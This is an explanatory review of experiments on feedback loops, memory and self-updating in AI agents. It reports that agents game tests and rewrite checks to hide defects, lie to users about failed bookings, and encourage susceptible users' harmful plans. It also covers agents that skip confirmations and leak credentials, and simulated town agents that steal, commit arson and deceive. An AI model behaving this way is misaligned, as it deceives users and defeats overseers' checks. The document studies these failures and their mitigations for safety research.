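A language model's outputs can shape its later inputs without any training. When a model revises its work in response to results, its weights stay fixed, but the earlier attempts and results become part of the text it reads next. Alexander Pan and colleagues described a failure of this loop in 2024 and called it *in-context reward hacking*. Over repeated rounds, the model gets better at the stated objective and worse at something the objective left out. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts two examples from Pan and colleagues. In one, GPT-4 revised tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. In the other, a GPT-3.5 agent tried to delete protected files to finish a task.

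Wan and colleagues reran the tweet experiment with four models, using GPT-3.5 instead of real readers to score engagement. Toxicity tended to rise over the rounds in 55% of runs with GPT-3.5, 69% with Qwen2.5-72B, 76% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama-3.1-405B. Random fluctuation alone would produce a rise in about half of runs, so GPT-3.5's figure is barely above chance. A test of the average trend still showed an increase. In a second experiment, with simulated tools, the four models acted unsafely in 22% to 33% of runs.

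The proposed remedy has the model write three to five safety constraints for the task before it acts, then generate, combine and rank several candidate actions. This lowered the unsafe share to between 4% and 7%. With the remedy in place, toxicity rose in 37% to 53% of runs, about the rate expected by chance.

Those models are old, but the problem also appears in models from 2025. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models 184 programming problems with a few example tests each, and swapped the expected outputs of two tests so that both were wrong. After each attempt, the model saw one test its program had failed and could revise the program. The researchers scored every version on hidden tests that were all correct.

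| Share of programs correct | First attempt | After 1 revision | After 8 revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.9% | 60.5% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B after reinforcement learning | 47.0% | 41.5% | 41.4% |
| Same, with wrong tests included in training | 47.7% | 50.6% | 50.5% |

The two versions of Qwen3 were less than one point apart on the first attempt and nine points apart after eight revisions. GPT-5 tended to change its solution to pass a wrong test, then undo the change when a correct test failed, while Claude's errors more often accumulated. On the original problems, where the tests were correct, Claude improved from one revision to the next.

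In most models, 40% to 70% of the bad revisions changed the program so that it solved a different problem from the one in the instructions. "Hacking" may be too strong a word for this, since a programmer who trusted the tests more than the written problem would do the same. Few of the bad revisions were crude cheats. In one that was, the task was to recognize prime numbers, and after a wrong test the model added a line that declared 0 to be prime.

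Chen and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning raised the number of such revisions from 229 to 855 in Qwen3 8B, and that adding wrong tests to the training data cut it to 85. The rise partly reflects better programming, since they counted a revision only if the new program passed all the correct example tests as well as a wrong one. The model trained with wrong tests also did slightly worse on a separate benchmark of new problems.

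Several other experiments found a gap between the score used inside the loop and a check outside it. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, had agents repeatedly optimize code. The measured score rose with no gain on the real task in 73.8% of the optimizations of GPU programs and 46.8% of the optimizations in a set of algorithm problems. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) had one model both write and grade an essay, and compared its grades with human readers' grades to detect hacking. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) reports that models exploited flawed instructions 50% to 70% of the time, and that having the models criticize and rewrite the instructions typically removed over 90% of the flaw.

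### Learning from users' ratings

User ratings create a slower loop: a model's replies influence the ratings, and developers train the next version on those ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each iteration, the model talked with users simulated by language models, and the researchers retrained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising.

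Harmful behavior emerged within a few iterations. In one setting, users asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the users could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to take drugs or steal, and it learned to encourage them because they gave good ratings when it did.

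Most real users would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users susceptible. The background text for these users suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. When just 2% of users were susceptible, the model still learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The same thing happened when the background text set the susceptible users apart in other ways, without describing them as gullible.

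The models' scores on standard benchmarks for flattery and toxicity often didn't change, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the scores matched the original model's. A larger benchmark wouldn't help much, because the benchmarks didn't draw on this population of users at all. The cue that a user is susceptible is a trigger in Srivastava's sense, and the model learned to respond to it through ordinary training on ratings.

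The remedies they tried were only partly effective:

- Mixing in standard safety data barely reduced the harmful behavior, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was.
- Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather.

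The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The main weakness is that all the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in one setting unrealistic. The training also rewarded results only one or two turns ahead. When they extended this to as many as ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase, so the experiments don't show what happens when developers optimize for a user's satisfaction over months.

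### Training one step at a time

If harmful strategies need several steps, a developer might train a model so that later steps never affect what it learns about earlier ones. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed such a method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximize

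reward now + expected later rewards

while MONA maximizes

reward now + an overseer's approval of the action

The overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be without seeing its results. A model can still learn to plan ahead, but only through plans whose steps look sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing from an early step that secretly prepares a later trick.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, and training scored the code on those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower in training but wrote code that did better on independent tests.

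In the second setting, a model summarizes a loan application without mentioning nationality, then decides from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. The ordinarily trained model was more accurate than is possible without using nationality, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without this information, and changing the stated nationality had no effect on its performance.

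The third setting is a small grid on which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original project's released data. After ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes. After MONA, it never blocked the camera and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

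MONA can't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattering the user. It also rules out good strategies that the overseer wouldn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and that MONA would probably not have found. They advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they considered monitoring for bad behavior sufficient.

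The approval also must not depend on results. When the researchers based it on how a frozen copy of a model finished the loan task, the hidden signals about nationality came back. But an overseer who judges only by foresight is hard to build. Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a simple learned one. The best agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original, so it may have avoided cheating only because it had learned very little.

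Krueger and colleagues' results suggest a further limit to MONA. Their agents also trained on one step at a time, but selection from outside brought the longer-term incentive back. A developer could also bring it back by training several models with MONA and keeping the one with the best long-run results.

### Training on a model's own outputs

The feedback loop is most direct when a model's outputs become training data for its successor. Each generation's outputs can either replace the old data or be added to all the earlier data, including the original real data. The two methods produce very similar models at first.

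The simplest model of this is a bell curve. Suppose someone fits a mean and a variance to n real measurements, draws n new values from the fitted curve, fits a new curve to those, and so on. The fit measures spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample's values than the true mean does. On average, the new variance is therefore too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n. After T replacements,

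expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵀ × the first model's variance

With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 replacements is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its original value. If the data accumulate instead, the k-th refit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(n(k + 1)²), because each new batch is a smaller share of the whole. The losses shrink so quickly that the total loss never reaches 1%.

| Refits | Replace: expected variance | Accumulate: expected variance |
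|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99.4% |

After one refit, the rules differ by less than one percentage point, while the variance of a single sample of 100 typically differs from the true value by about 14%, so nobody could tell from one such model which rule was used.

The median variance after 100 replacements is about 13%, which is below the mean for the same reason as in the coin gamble. Dividing by n − 1 when estimating the variance removes the bias, but the median still falls to about 36%.

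Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this kind of decline *model collapse*. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), they distinguish an early stage, in which models lose rare cases, from a late stage, in which the outputs shrink to a narrow range. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that, in their linear regression result, error grows in proportion to the number of generations under replacement but stays below a fixed limit under accumulation. The two groups' findings are compatible because data can cause decline when replaced and still allow stability when accumulated.

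Researchers still disagree about how much accumulation helps. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites some studies in which it keeps error from growing without limit, and others that conclude that it only delays collapse or that collapse persists when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Context Collapse* describes a proof by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible.

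Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, accumulation fails to prevent collapse even in the bell-curve example. After 100 refits, the pool holds 10,100 values and the fitted mean is typically off by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.01 for 10,100 real values. The 100 real values alone would give an error of 0.10, so adding 10,000 synthetic values has made the estimate slightly worse. The error is still bounded, so accumulation can prevent a runaway decline, but it doesn't make synthetic data a substitute for real data.

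A little new real data also helps. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. In the bell-curve example, if one of every 100 values is a new real measurement and the rest are replacements, the expected variance settles at about 66% of its original value instead of falling toward zero.

The effect of accumulating data also depends on the rest of the training process. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* studies systems that first select variables and then fit a model to them. If the selection step drops a variable that matters, keeping the old data for the fit doesn't restore it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) proposes a more cautious procedure for language models. A strong labeler supplies verified answers to the synthetic questions, all the verified data accumulate,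 and each new model starts from the same base model instead of from its predecessor.

A developer who controls the training data can find out which rule applies by reading the code, without running 100 generations. This is harder to find out when the data comes from the web. As *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* points out, the web increasingly contains synthetic text that is indistinguishable from human writing, so a developer who collects it may not know how much of it came from earlier models.

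## Experiments on agents that keep memories or rewrite their own instructions

A *self-updating agent* changes its own memory, instructions, tools or weights based on its experience after deployment. In most of the experiments below, the weights stay fixed, and the agent software adds saved notes or past conversations to the model's input on later tasks.

### Separating memory from everything else that changes

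Running an agent with a memory for a long time and counting its mistakes can give a misleading measure of memory's effect. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an email assistant the mailbox of one employee at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The mailbox held 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001, which became more frequent and covered more sensitive topics over time. The assistant's safety violations, such as leaking private information, accumulated. They also accumulated for an assistant with no memory, so the rising count could not show how much memory had contributed.

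Al-Tawaha and colleagues wrote a set of test requests, or probes, and gave the agent the same ones at different stages to hold the inputs fixed. At each stage they emptied the memory, refilled it by replaying the first 200, 400 or more interactions, and ran 40 probes against a read-only snapshot, so no probe could affect the next. They also ran each probe with the same model and no memory. A violation counted as memory-induced only if the answer with memory was unsafe, the answer without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. A language model judged safety and agreed with human raters on about 91% of 855 cases.

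One study tested eight memory designs on Enron emails and on two simulated offices (a medical practice and a university registrar). None of the messages was an attack. In one failure, the memory system processed two emails, one promising an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other promising a colleague £25,000. It stored a summary that gave £15,000 to £25,000 as the range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

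In the simulated offices, violation rates usually rose as the memory filled. Memory designs that search broadly through old material reached rates of about 30% to 50%, while a short-term memory that favors recent material mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Rates were lower on Enron mail, but the designs ranked in the same order. Designs that often retrieve summaries also tended to do worse than those that retrieve the original wording.

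To test whether the rise came from the amount of stored material or the order in which it arrived, Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the interactions, first in blocks of 50 and then one by one. Rates still rose as the history grew, although shuffling one by one substantially lowered them for one design that arranges memories in a tree. For most designs, then, the amount of material mattered more than its order.

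These percentages do not estimate how often memory causes violations in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the probes from harmless requests on which at least one design had failed in a pilot run. If the pilot used well-filled memories, this choice could also have produced part of the upward slope. Rates on a second set of probes, sampled at random, were lower but also rose, which is better evidence of an increase. The measure counts only cases in which memory made a safe answer unsafe, not those in which it made an unsafe answer safe.

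The same team found a similar rise in agents that work on a user's computer. On the platforms OpenClaw and SecLaw, an agent can read files and run commands, and it keeps its memory in plain text files. Each of 20 probes gave the agent a routine developer task, such as checking that a service is running, and the agent's memory held an earlier note of its own about that task. Following the note exposed passwords or other credentials. The researchers made each credential a unique string so that a text search could detect every leak. They then added up to 20,000 tokens (words and word fragments) of harmless, unrelated developer history to the memory.

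Leaks became more common with longer histories in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the unsafe step. Comparisons between single combinations are less reliable because they rest on few probes. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached a leak rate of 10% on OpenClaw (two probes) and 30% on SecLaw (six probes). Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a long history draws attention away from safety instructions, and that routine talk of configuration files makes credentials seem ordinary. The history they added was long and also contained such talk, so adding the same amount of text about cooking instead would help to separate the two explanations.

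### Agents that edit their own instructions and tools

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests a personal assistant that writes down lessons after feedback on a task and can turn them into lasting changes to itself. Depending on the version of the experiment, it can change its standing instructions, its procedures for handling memory, or its reusable tools. Each of the benchmark's 48 sequences has five tasks during which the assistant may update itself, followed by five safety tests with updating switched off. A paired assistant that never updates itself takes the same safety tests.

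Across three models, self-updating raised the share of test tasks completed from 35.7% to 47.2%. The self-updating assistants also had 316 safety failures in 720 tests, while the paired assistants had none. Some failures came from changes that had been useful earlier. For example, one assistant wrote a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

The zero is largely due to how Das and colleagues chose the tests. They started with safety tests that the non-updating assistant passed. An automated search then rewrote each test up to five times to find a version on which the updated assistant failed and the non-updating one stayed safe. This is a good way to find out whether such failures exist, but it provides little evidence of how common they are.

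A comparison less affected by selection includes every version of a test that the search tried. Out of 3,435 attempts each, the updated assistants failed 1,105 times (32%) and the others 833 times (24%), which shrinks the gap from 44 percentage points to eight. In 514 cases only the updated assistant failed, and in 242 only its partner did, so self-updating may have prevented some failures and caused others. Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference, though the reported significance tests treat rewritten versions of one task as independent. Even the eight-point gap may overstate the effect, because the search favored tests that separated the two assistants.

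In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call harmful changes of this kind *misevolution* and report larger effects from simple before-and-after comparisons. In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software repairs for three rounds and summarized the strategies it had learned. With these summaries in its prompt, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A control with unrelated text of the same length would show whether the strategies mattered or whether any long addition to the prompt weakens refusals.

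In another experiment, an automated search for the best way to organize a model's coding work arrived at a procedure of writing three solutions and choosing among them. The refusal rate for harmful requests then fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Nothing in the procedure looks unsafe, but the choosing step could favor the most detailed answer, which may be the most dangerous one when the request is harmful.

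Shao and colleagues also gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair gave the model a chance to write a tool, such as one for unpacking a compressed file. The second gave it a chance to reuse the tool in a situation with a possible hidden danger, such as a compressed file built to reach outside its folder. On average, the models handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. This shows that flaws can survive in saved tools, but not that saving the tools made unsafe behavior more likely, since an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might have made the same mistake.

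### Gradual declines and sudden changes

How long a test needs to be depends partly on whether an agent changes slowly or all at once. Shao and colleagues found examples of both. When models retrained themselves on problems they had generated, their safety scores drifted downward over 200 training steps. In a simulated customer-service agent with a memory, safety stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60 of 100. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

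A 50-round trial of this agent would have shown nothing wrong. The exact round in which the agent's behavior changed means little, because it depended on when an unreasonable customer happened to reward the agent, and because each check used only ten test requests. Regular checks on snapshots of the memory would reveal such a change soon after it happened, but earlier snapshots would give no warning.

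*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tracked how agents' behavior changed from round to round. The agents solved mathematics problems either by writing code, which carried a penalty of 0.7 points, or by reasoning directly, which carried a penalty of 0.2. The researchers trained two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B to use code where it helps. One version used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. The other used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded both correct answers and the use of code. The agents then worked through up to five rounds of easy problems, where the larger penalty for code brought no benefit, and carried a summary of their results forward. They then attempted hard problems.

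| Rounds of experience | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of code, GRPO model | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 17.2% |
| Accuracy, GRPO model | 59.2% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 45.2% |
| Accuracy, DPO model | 62.4% | 52.9% | 43.3% | 52.2% | 44.6% | 49.0% |
| Accuracy, base model | 54.8% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 50.3% |

After one round, the base model and the DPO model had the same accuracy, and after two rounds they were nine points apart. The models may have diverged, but the gap could also be chance, because the test had only 157 hard problems, of which the two models solved about 82 and 68. With two independent samples of this size, the difference typically varies by about nine problems, so a gap of 14 or more would arise by chance about one time in nine. After the third round, the DPO model was ahead. The agents' answers involved no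 randomness, so repeating the test would give the same figures, but using other problems might not. Since both models took the same test, comparing them problem by problem would give a more precise estimate.

Experience on easy problems clearly reduced the agents' use of code, but the evidence that it made them worse at hard problems is weaker. The GRPO model went from using code on about 90 of the 157 problems to using it on 27, a far larger drop than chance would produce. Its accuracy also fell, by about two and a half times the typical random variation. The base model's use of code dropped from 45.2% to 24.8%, but its accuracy fell by less than five points, which is within random variation.

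Han and colleagues describe the change as a loss of alignment, but it may have been a reasonable response to the incentives. Their example instructions are to maximize reward, with 1.2 points for a correct answer. Using code reduces the reward by half a point more than direct reasoning does, so it raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than about 42 percentage points. Correct answers to hard problems actually earned 5 points in the experiment, which lowers the threshold to 10 percentage points, but an agent that had seen only easy problems might not have known this.

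In a second experiment, eight agents repeatedly chose whether to join a scheme that paid only if enough of them joined. Early successes led more agents to join when the threshold was two or four, and early failures led agents to stop joining when it was six or eight.

### Harmless requests that become general rules

Much of what an agent remembers is ordinary instructions from its user, and these can cause harm when the agent applies them too widely. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask, and the agent finished the job and wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a high-stakes task, such as a $1.2 million payment run that included an unverified account. Asking the user or making one more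 check would have prevented the harm.

Without a memory, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the necessary check in fewer than 1% of episodes. With their own notes, they skipped it in 35% to 81%, depending on the model and the type of task. Five Claude models recorded the user's remark as a standing rule in 69% to 94% of their notes. Reading the notes would not have been enough to find the dangerous ones, because even notes that a judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

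Liang and colleagues also had agents repair outdated software tests, where changing the test was the right thing to do. They then gave the agents ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Without memory, four Claude models cheated at almost the same rate, between 28% and 30%. Notes from ten repair sessions raised the rate by 4 percentage points for Sonnet 4.6, 16 for Sonnet 5, 19 for Opus 4.7 and 45 for Opus 4.8.

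The four models had matching scores even though they behaved differently. Runs that reached a limit of 300 messages counted as not cheating. Among finished runs without memory, cheating rates ranged from 30% to 88%, so a tester who looked at those runs separately would have seen differences before memory was added. With notes, the cheating rate of the newer model Claude Fable 5 rose from 22% to 34% among finished runs, but only from 18% to 19% across all runs.

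In a related experiment, a software test correctly failed because a safeguard was broken, such as a permission check that gave unknown users administrator rights. The agent could not edit the faulty code, so the right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. Sonnet 5 changed the test to hide the defect in 3% of episodes without memory and in 54% after one repair session. For Opus 4.7, the rate was 12% without memory, 10.5% after one session and 70% after five, so a trial with only one earlier session would have missed the increase.

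Each of these rates after repair sessions comes from 600 episodes but only six sets of notes, so the number of independent cases is closer to six than to 600, as with failures that cluster by company. This may explain why the rate for Opus 4.8 was 41% after ten sessions but 18% after fifteen.

A user's personal tastes can affect an agent's professional work in the same way. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes to skim novels. An agent that remembers this may choose "quick" over "comprehensive" validation before merging a large product catalog. The researchers built 105 such scenarios and tested eight models. Memories of an irrelevant preference pushed 38% to 83% of the critical settings in a harmful direction. Neutral memories of the same length and format did so for only 5% to 12%, so the effect came from the content of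 the memories, not just their presence.

This too is a worst case, because an automated process had refined each scenario to produce as much drift as possible in GPT-5.2. To see how much the effect depended on that tailoring, Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios involving the same kind of preference. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro still showed 85% of the original effect, and GPT-5.4 showed 41%. They also scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 10% as having settings that might drift. They induced drift in 42 of 50 flagged tools, but in only 3 of 50 unflagged ones.

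### Rules that reproduce their own errors

An agent can relearn a mistaken rule after the rule is deleted from its memory. Suppose a shopping agent wrongly concludes that the first search result is always the best buy. It follows the rule for a while, and its records fill up with purchases of first results. If someone then deletes the rule, the agent may derive it again the next time it looks through those records for lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. Consistent with this, they found that the rules an agent had used earlier were associated with the ones it derived later. The association does not prove that the old rules caused the new ones, since a confusing task could lead an agent to make the same mistake twice.

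Their experiments on memory design give firmer evidence that stored rules can hurt performance. Agents practiced for ten rounds on household, shopping or science tasks in simulated environments, then attempted new tasks with their memories frozen. One design stored records of past attempts, another stored rules derived from them, and a third stored both. The researchers' own design kept only the records. It could derive rules for the current task but discarded them afterward. The averages below cover three models on all three kinds of task.

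| What the agent keeps | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Rules derived from the records | 49.0% |
| Records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary rules for each task | 59.9% |

A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent stored the rules after using them. Agents that discarded the rules did better in all four settings tested. The largest difference was on household tasks with the model Llama 4 Scout, where agents that discarded the rules succeeded 54.7% of the time, compared with 26.7% for those that kept them.

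Liang and colleagues' results also favor full records over notes. In the test with broken safeguards, Sonnet 5 hid the defect in 82% of episodes when it had its own notes from ten repair sessions, but in only 1% when it had full transcripts of the same sessions. A transcript shows that the user's permission concerned a to-do file, or that the test really was outdated, and a note can lose that detail. But Opus 4.8 skipped confirmation about equally often with notes and with transcripts, at around 16%. Full records also pose a privacy risk, because they keep the details that Al-Tawaha and colleagues' office assistants leaked.

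### How much memory helps

Despite its title, *More Memory, Worse Agents* reports that memory usually helped. Agents that kept records beat agents with no memory in all nine combinations of model and task, by 13 percentage points on average, and so did agents that kept only rules. Memory did hurt performance with some of the older methods that Wang and colleagues tested. For example, ExpeL, which stores general lessons, lowered Llama 4 Scout's success rate on household tasks to 7.2%, from 29.3% without memory.

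The benefit can also take time to appear. *MemGuard* (2026) describes agents that work through a long series of tasks with a growing memory that is never reset. An existing memory system called ReasoningBank pulled ahead of the memoryless agent only gradually. A system that also stores signals about whether each memory has proved correct had a clearer lead, especially late in the series. A test that starts every task with an empty memory would miss both this gain and the harms.

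A bad memory may do little harm if the agent can also consult a reliable source. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tested four small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. On questions they could answer only from memory, a correct memory raised accuracy from about 35%, near chance, to 94–100%, while an outdated memory lowered it to almost zero. When a reliable tool also supplied the answer, an outdated memory reduced only the smallest model's accuracy, by 18 points.

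Agents with memories also fail for reasons unrelated to memory. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 failures by such agents, all on tasks that the same agents had solved in three out of three attempts without memory. A language model compared each failure with a successful run and traced 52% of the failures to a memory that the agent had followed. The most common reason was that the memory was wrong. The other 48% had no visible link to memory, and some of these were probably due to chance, since an agent that solves a task three times can still fail on the fourth.

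### Monitors and design choices that reduced harm

A memory has to reach the model before it can cause harm, so a monitor can check it before the model answers. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built one that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved memories. It caught 97% of memory-induced violations in the medical office and 98% at the registrar, but it also raised many false alarms. Their reported scores imply that only about 54% of the alarms in the medical office and 40% at the registrar were correct, and the share would be lower in ordinary use, where violations are rarer.

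Das and colleagues instead monitored the written reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. Their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. If 1% of outputs were harmful in ordinary use, a monitor with these rates would flag about 103 of every 1,000 outputs, and only about seven of those would be harmful. The monitor caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that followed changes to tools. A flaw in a tool's code may not show up in the reasoning of the agent that runs it.

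Instructions to be careful with memories helped less. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals of harmful requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. When Dabas and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories, the share of harmful settings fell from 50% to 33%, but it was 7% with neutral memories.

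They also tried having a separate model filter out irrelevant memories first. This worked perfectly on their own scenarios, in which the memories had nothing to do with the task. On 50 harder cases, the filter kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through 10% of the irrelevant ones. One relevant memory, for a meal-planning task, was that the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which implies a vegetarian diet.

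Changing the design of the memory avoids some of these problems. A memory that favors recent material had the lowest violation rates in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' experiments, but it loses much of the benefit of a long memory. Wang and colleagues' design, which discards derived rules after each task, looks more promising because it raised success rates and, on average, required fewer calls to the model than the other memory designs. But they measured task success, not safety, so nobody yet knows whether their design would also have prevented the leaks and skipped checks found in the other experiments.

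## Towns and shops run by AI agents for weeks or months

Most experiments on memory load a chosen history into an agent and then test the agent. A few projects instead leave agents running so that the history builds up as they act. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at Emergence AI ran five copies of a simulated town for 15 days each.

### Five towns with the same start

Each town had ten agents with roles such as scientist, risk researcher or resource strategist. They had more than 120 tools, including tools for talking, voting, theft and arson, and they kept memories, diaries and records of their relationships. Each agent's energy fell constantly, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. The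 agents could amend the town's constitution if 70% of them agreed.

All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions. In each of four towns, a different model ran all ten agents, and the fifth town mixed the four models. The crime counts below come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's online summary, and the other figures come from the paper.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Recorded crimes | New articles in the constitution | Verified deceptions |
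|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The Gemini town had the most crimes, but none of its agents died. The GPT-5-mini town had almost no crime, but its agents neglected to keep themselves alive, and all ten were dead within a week.

The crime totals also depend on how long each town lasted. The Gemini town recorded nearly four times as many crimes as the Grok town, which died out after about four days, but both averaged between 45 and 46 crimes a day while they lasted. In the mixed town, crime rose quickly and then leveled off. Emergence AI reports that it leveled off when seven of the ten agents died. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but the deaths are a simpler explanation.

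Agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favor. Akkil and colleagues call this rubber-stamping. The voting rule may explain part of it, because a proposal passed automatically once six agents other than its author voted for it. Proposals received an average of 5.7 votes, so voting may often have closed before anyone could object. Agents in the mixed town voted the most and were close to deadlock. Nobody voted in the GPT-5-mini town.

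### No crimes, but the most verified lies

Crimes were easy to count because each one used a dedicated tool. To find lies, Akkil and colleagues had a language model classify all 70,489 logged actions, then checked the messages it flagged as deceptive against the town's records. Typically, an agent told the others it had no credits left and would soon shut down, while the ledger showed it still had some. The Claude town had no crimes but the most verified cases of deception. Another 11 flagged messages there were part of declared experiments, in which agents spread false claims to see how the others would respond.

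Only 17 of the 44 flags in the mixed and Gemini towns held up when checked against the records. Some of the others were truthful reports of thefts and fires.

The evidence that agents lied is stronger than the evidence for how the towns rank. A lie sent to five agents counted five times, and the 29 flagged messages in the Claude town came from about six incidents. That town also kept ten agents active for the whole run, while the Grok town's four cases came in about four days, so both towns averaged roughly one a day. Still, judging the Claude town by its crime record would have missed the lying, which was its main form of misconduct.

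### The same model in different company

Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in a town of their own and in 0.4% in the mixed town. The rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2% for Gemini agents and rose from zero to 0.04% for Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behavior depends partly on the norms of the population around it.

The Grok comparison is confounded because the agents' roles changed along with the models around them. In the mixed town, Grok ran only three agents: the scientist, the capability architect and the intelligence specialist. In its own town it ran all ten, including a "conflict mediator" whose instructions called for physical confrontations. Comparing the same three roles in both towns would help separate the effect of the roles from that of the other models, and the logs that Emergence AI released should make this possible.

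The Claude result depends on one agent, the risk researcher Kade. Kade committed no crimes in 1,826 actions in the Claude town and three in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. All three came on day 10, after the Gemini agent Flora had twice burned down Kade's home and the library. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from Flora twice. At the mixed town's rate, the expected number of crimes in 1,826 actions is 1.3, so the zero in the Claude town could easily be due to chance.

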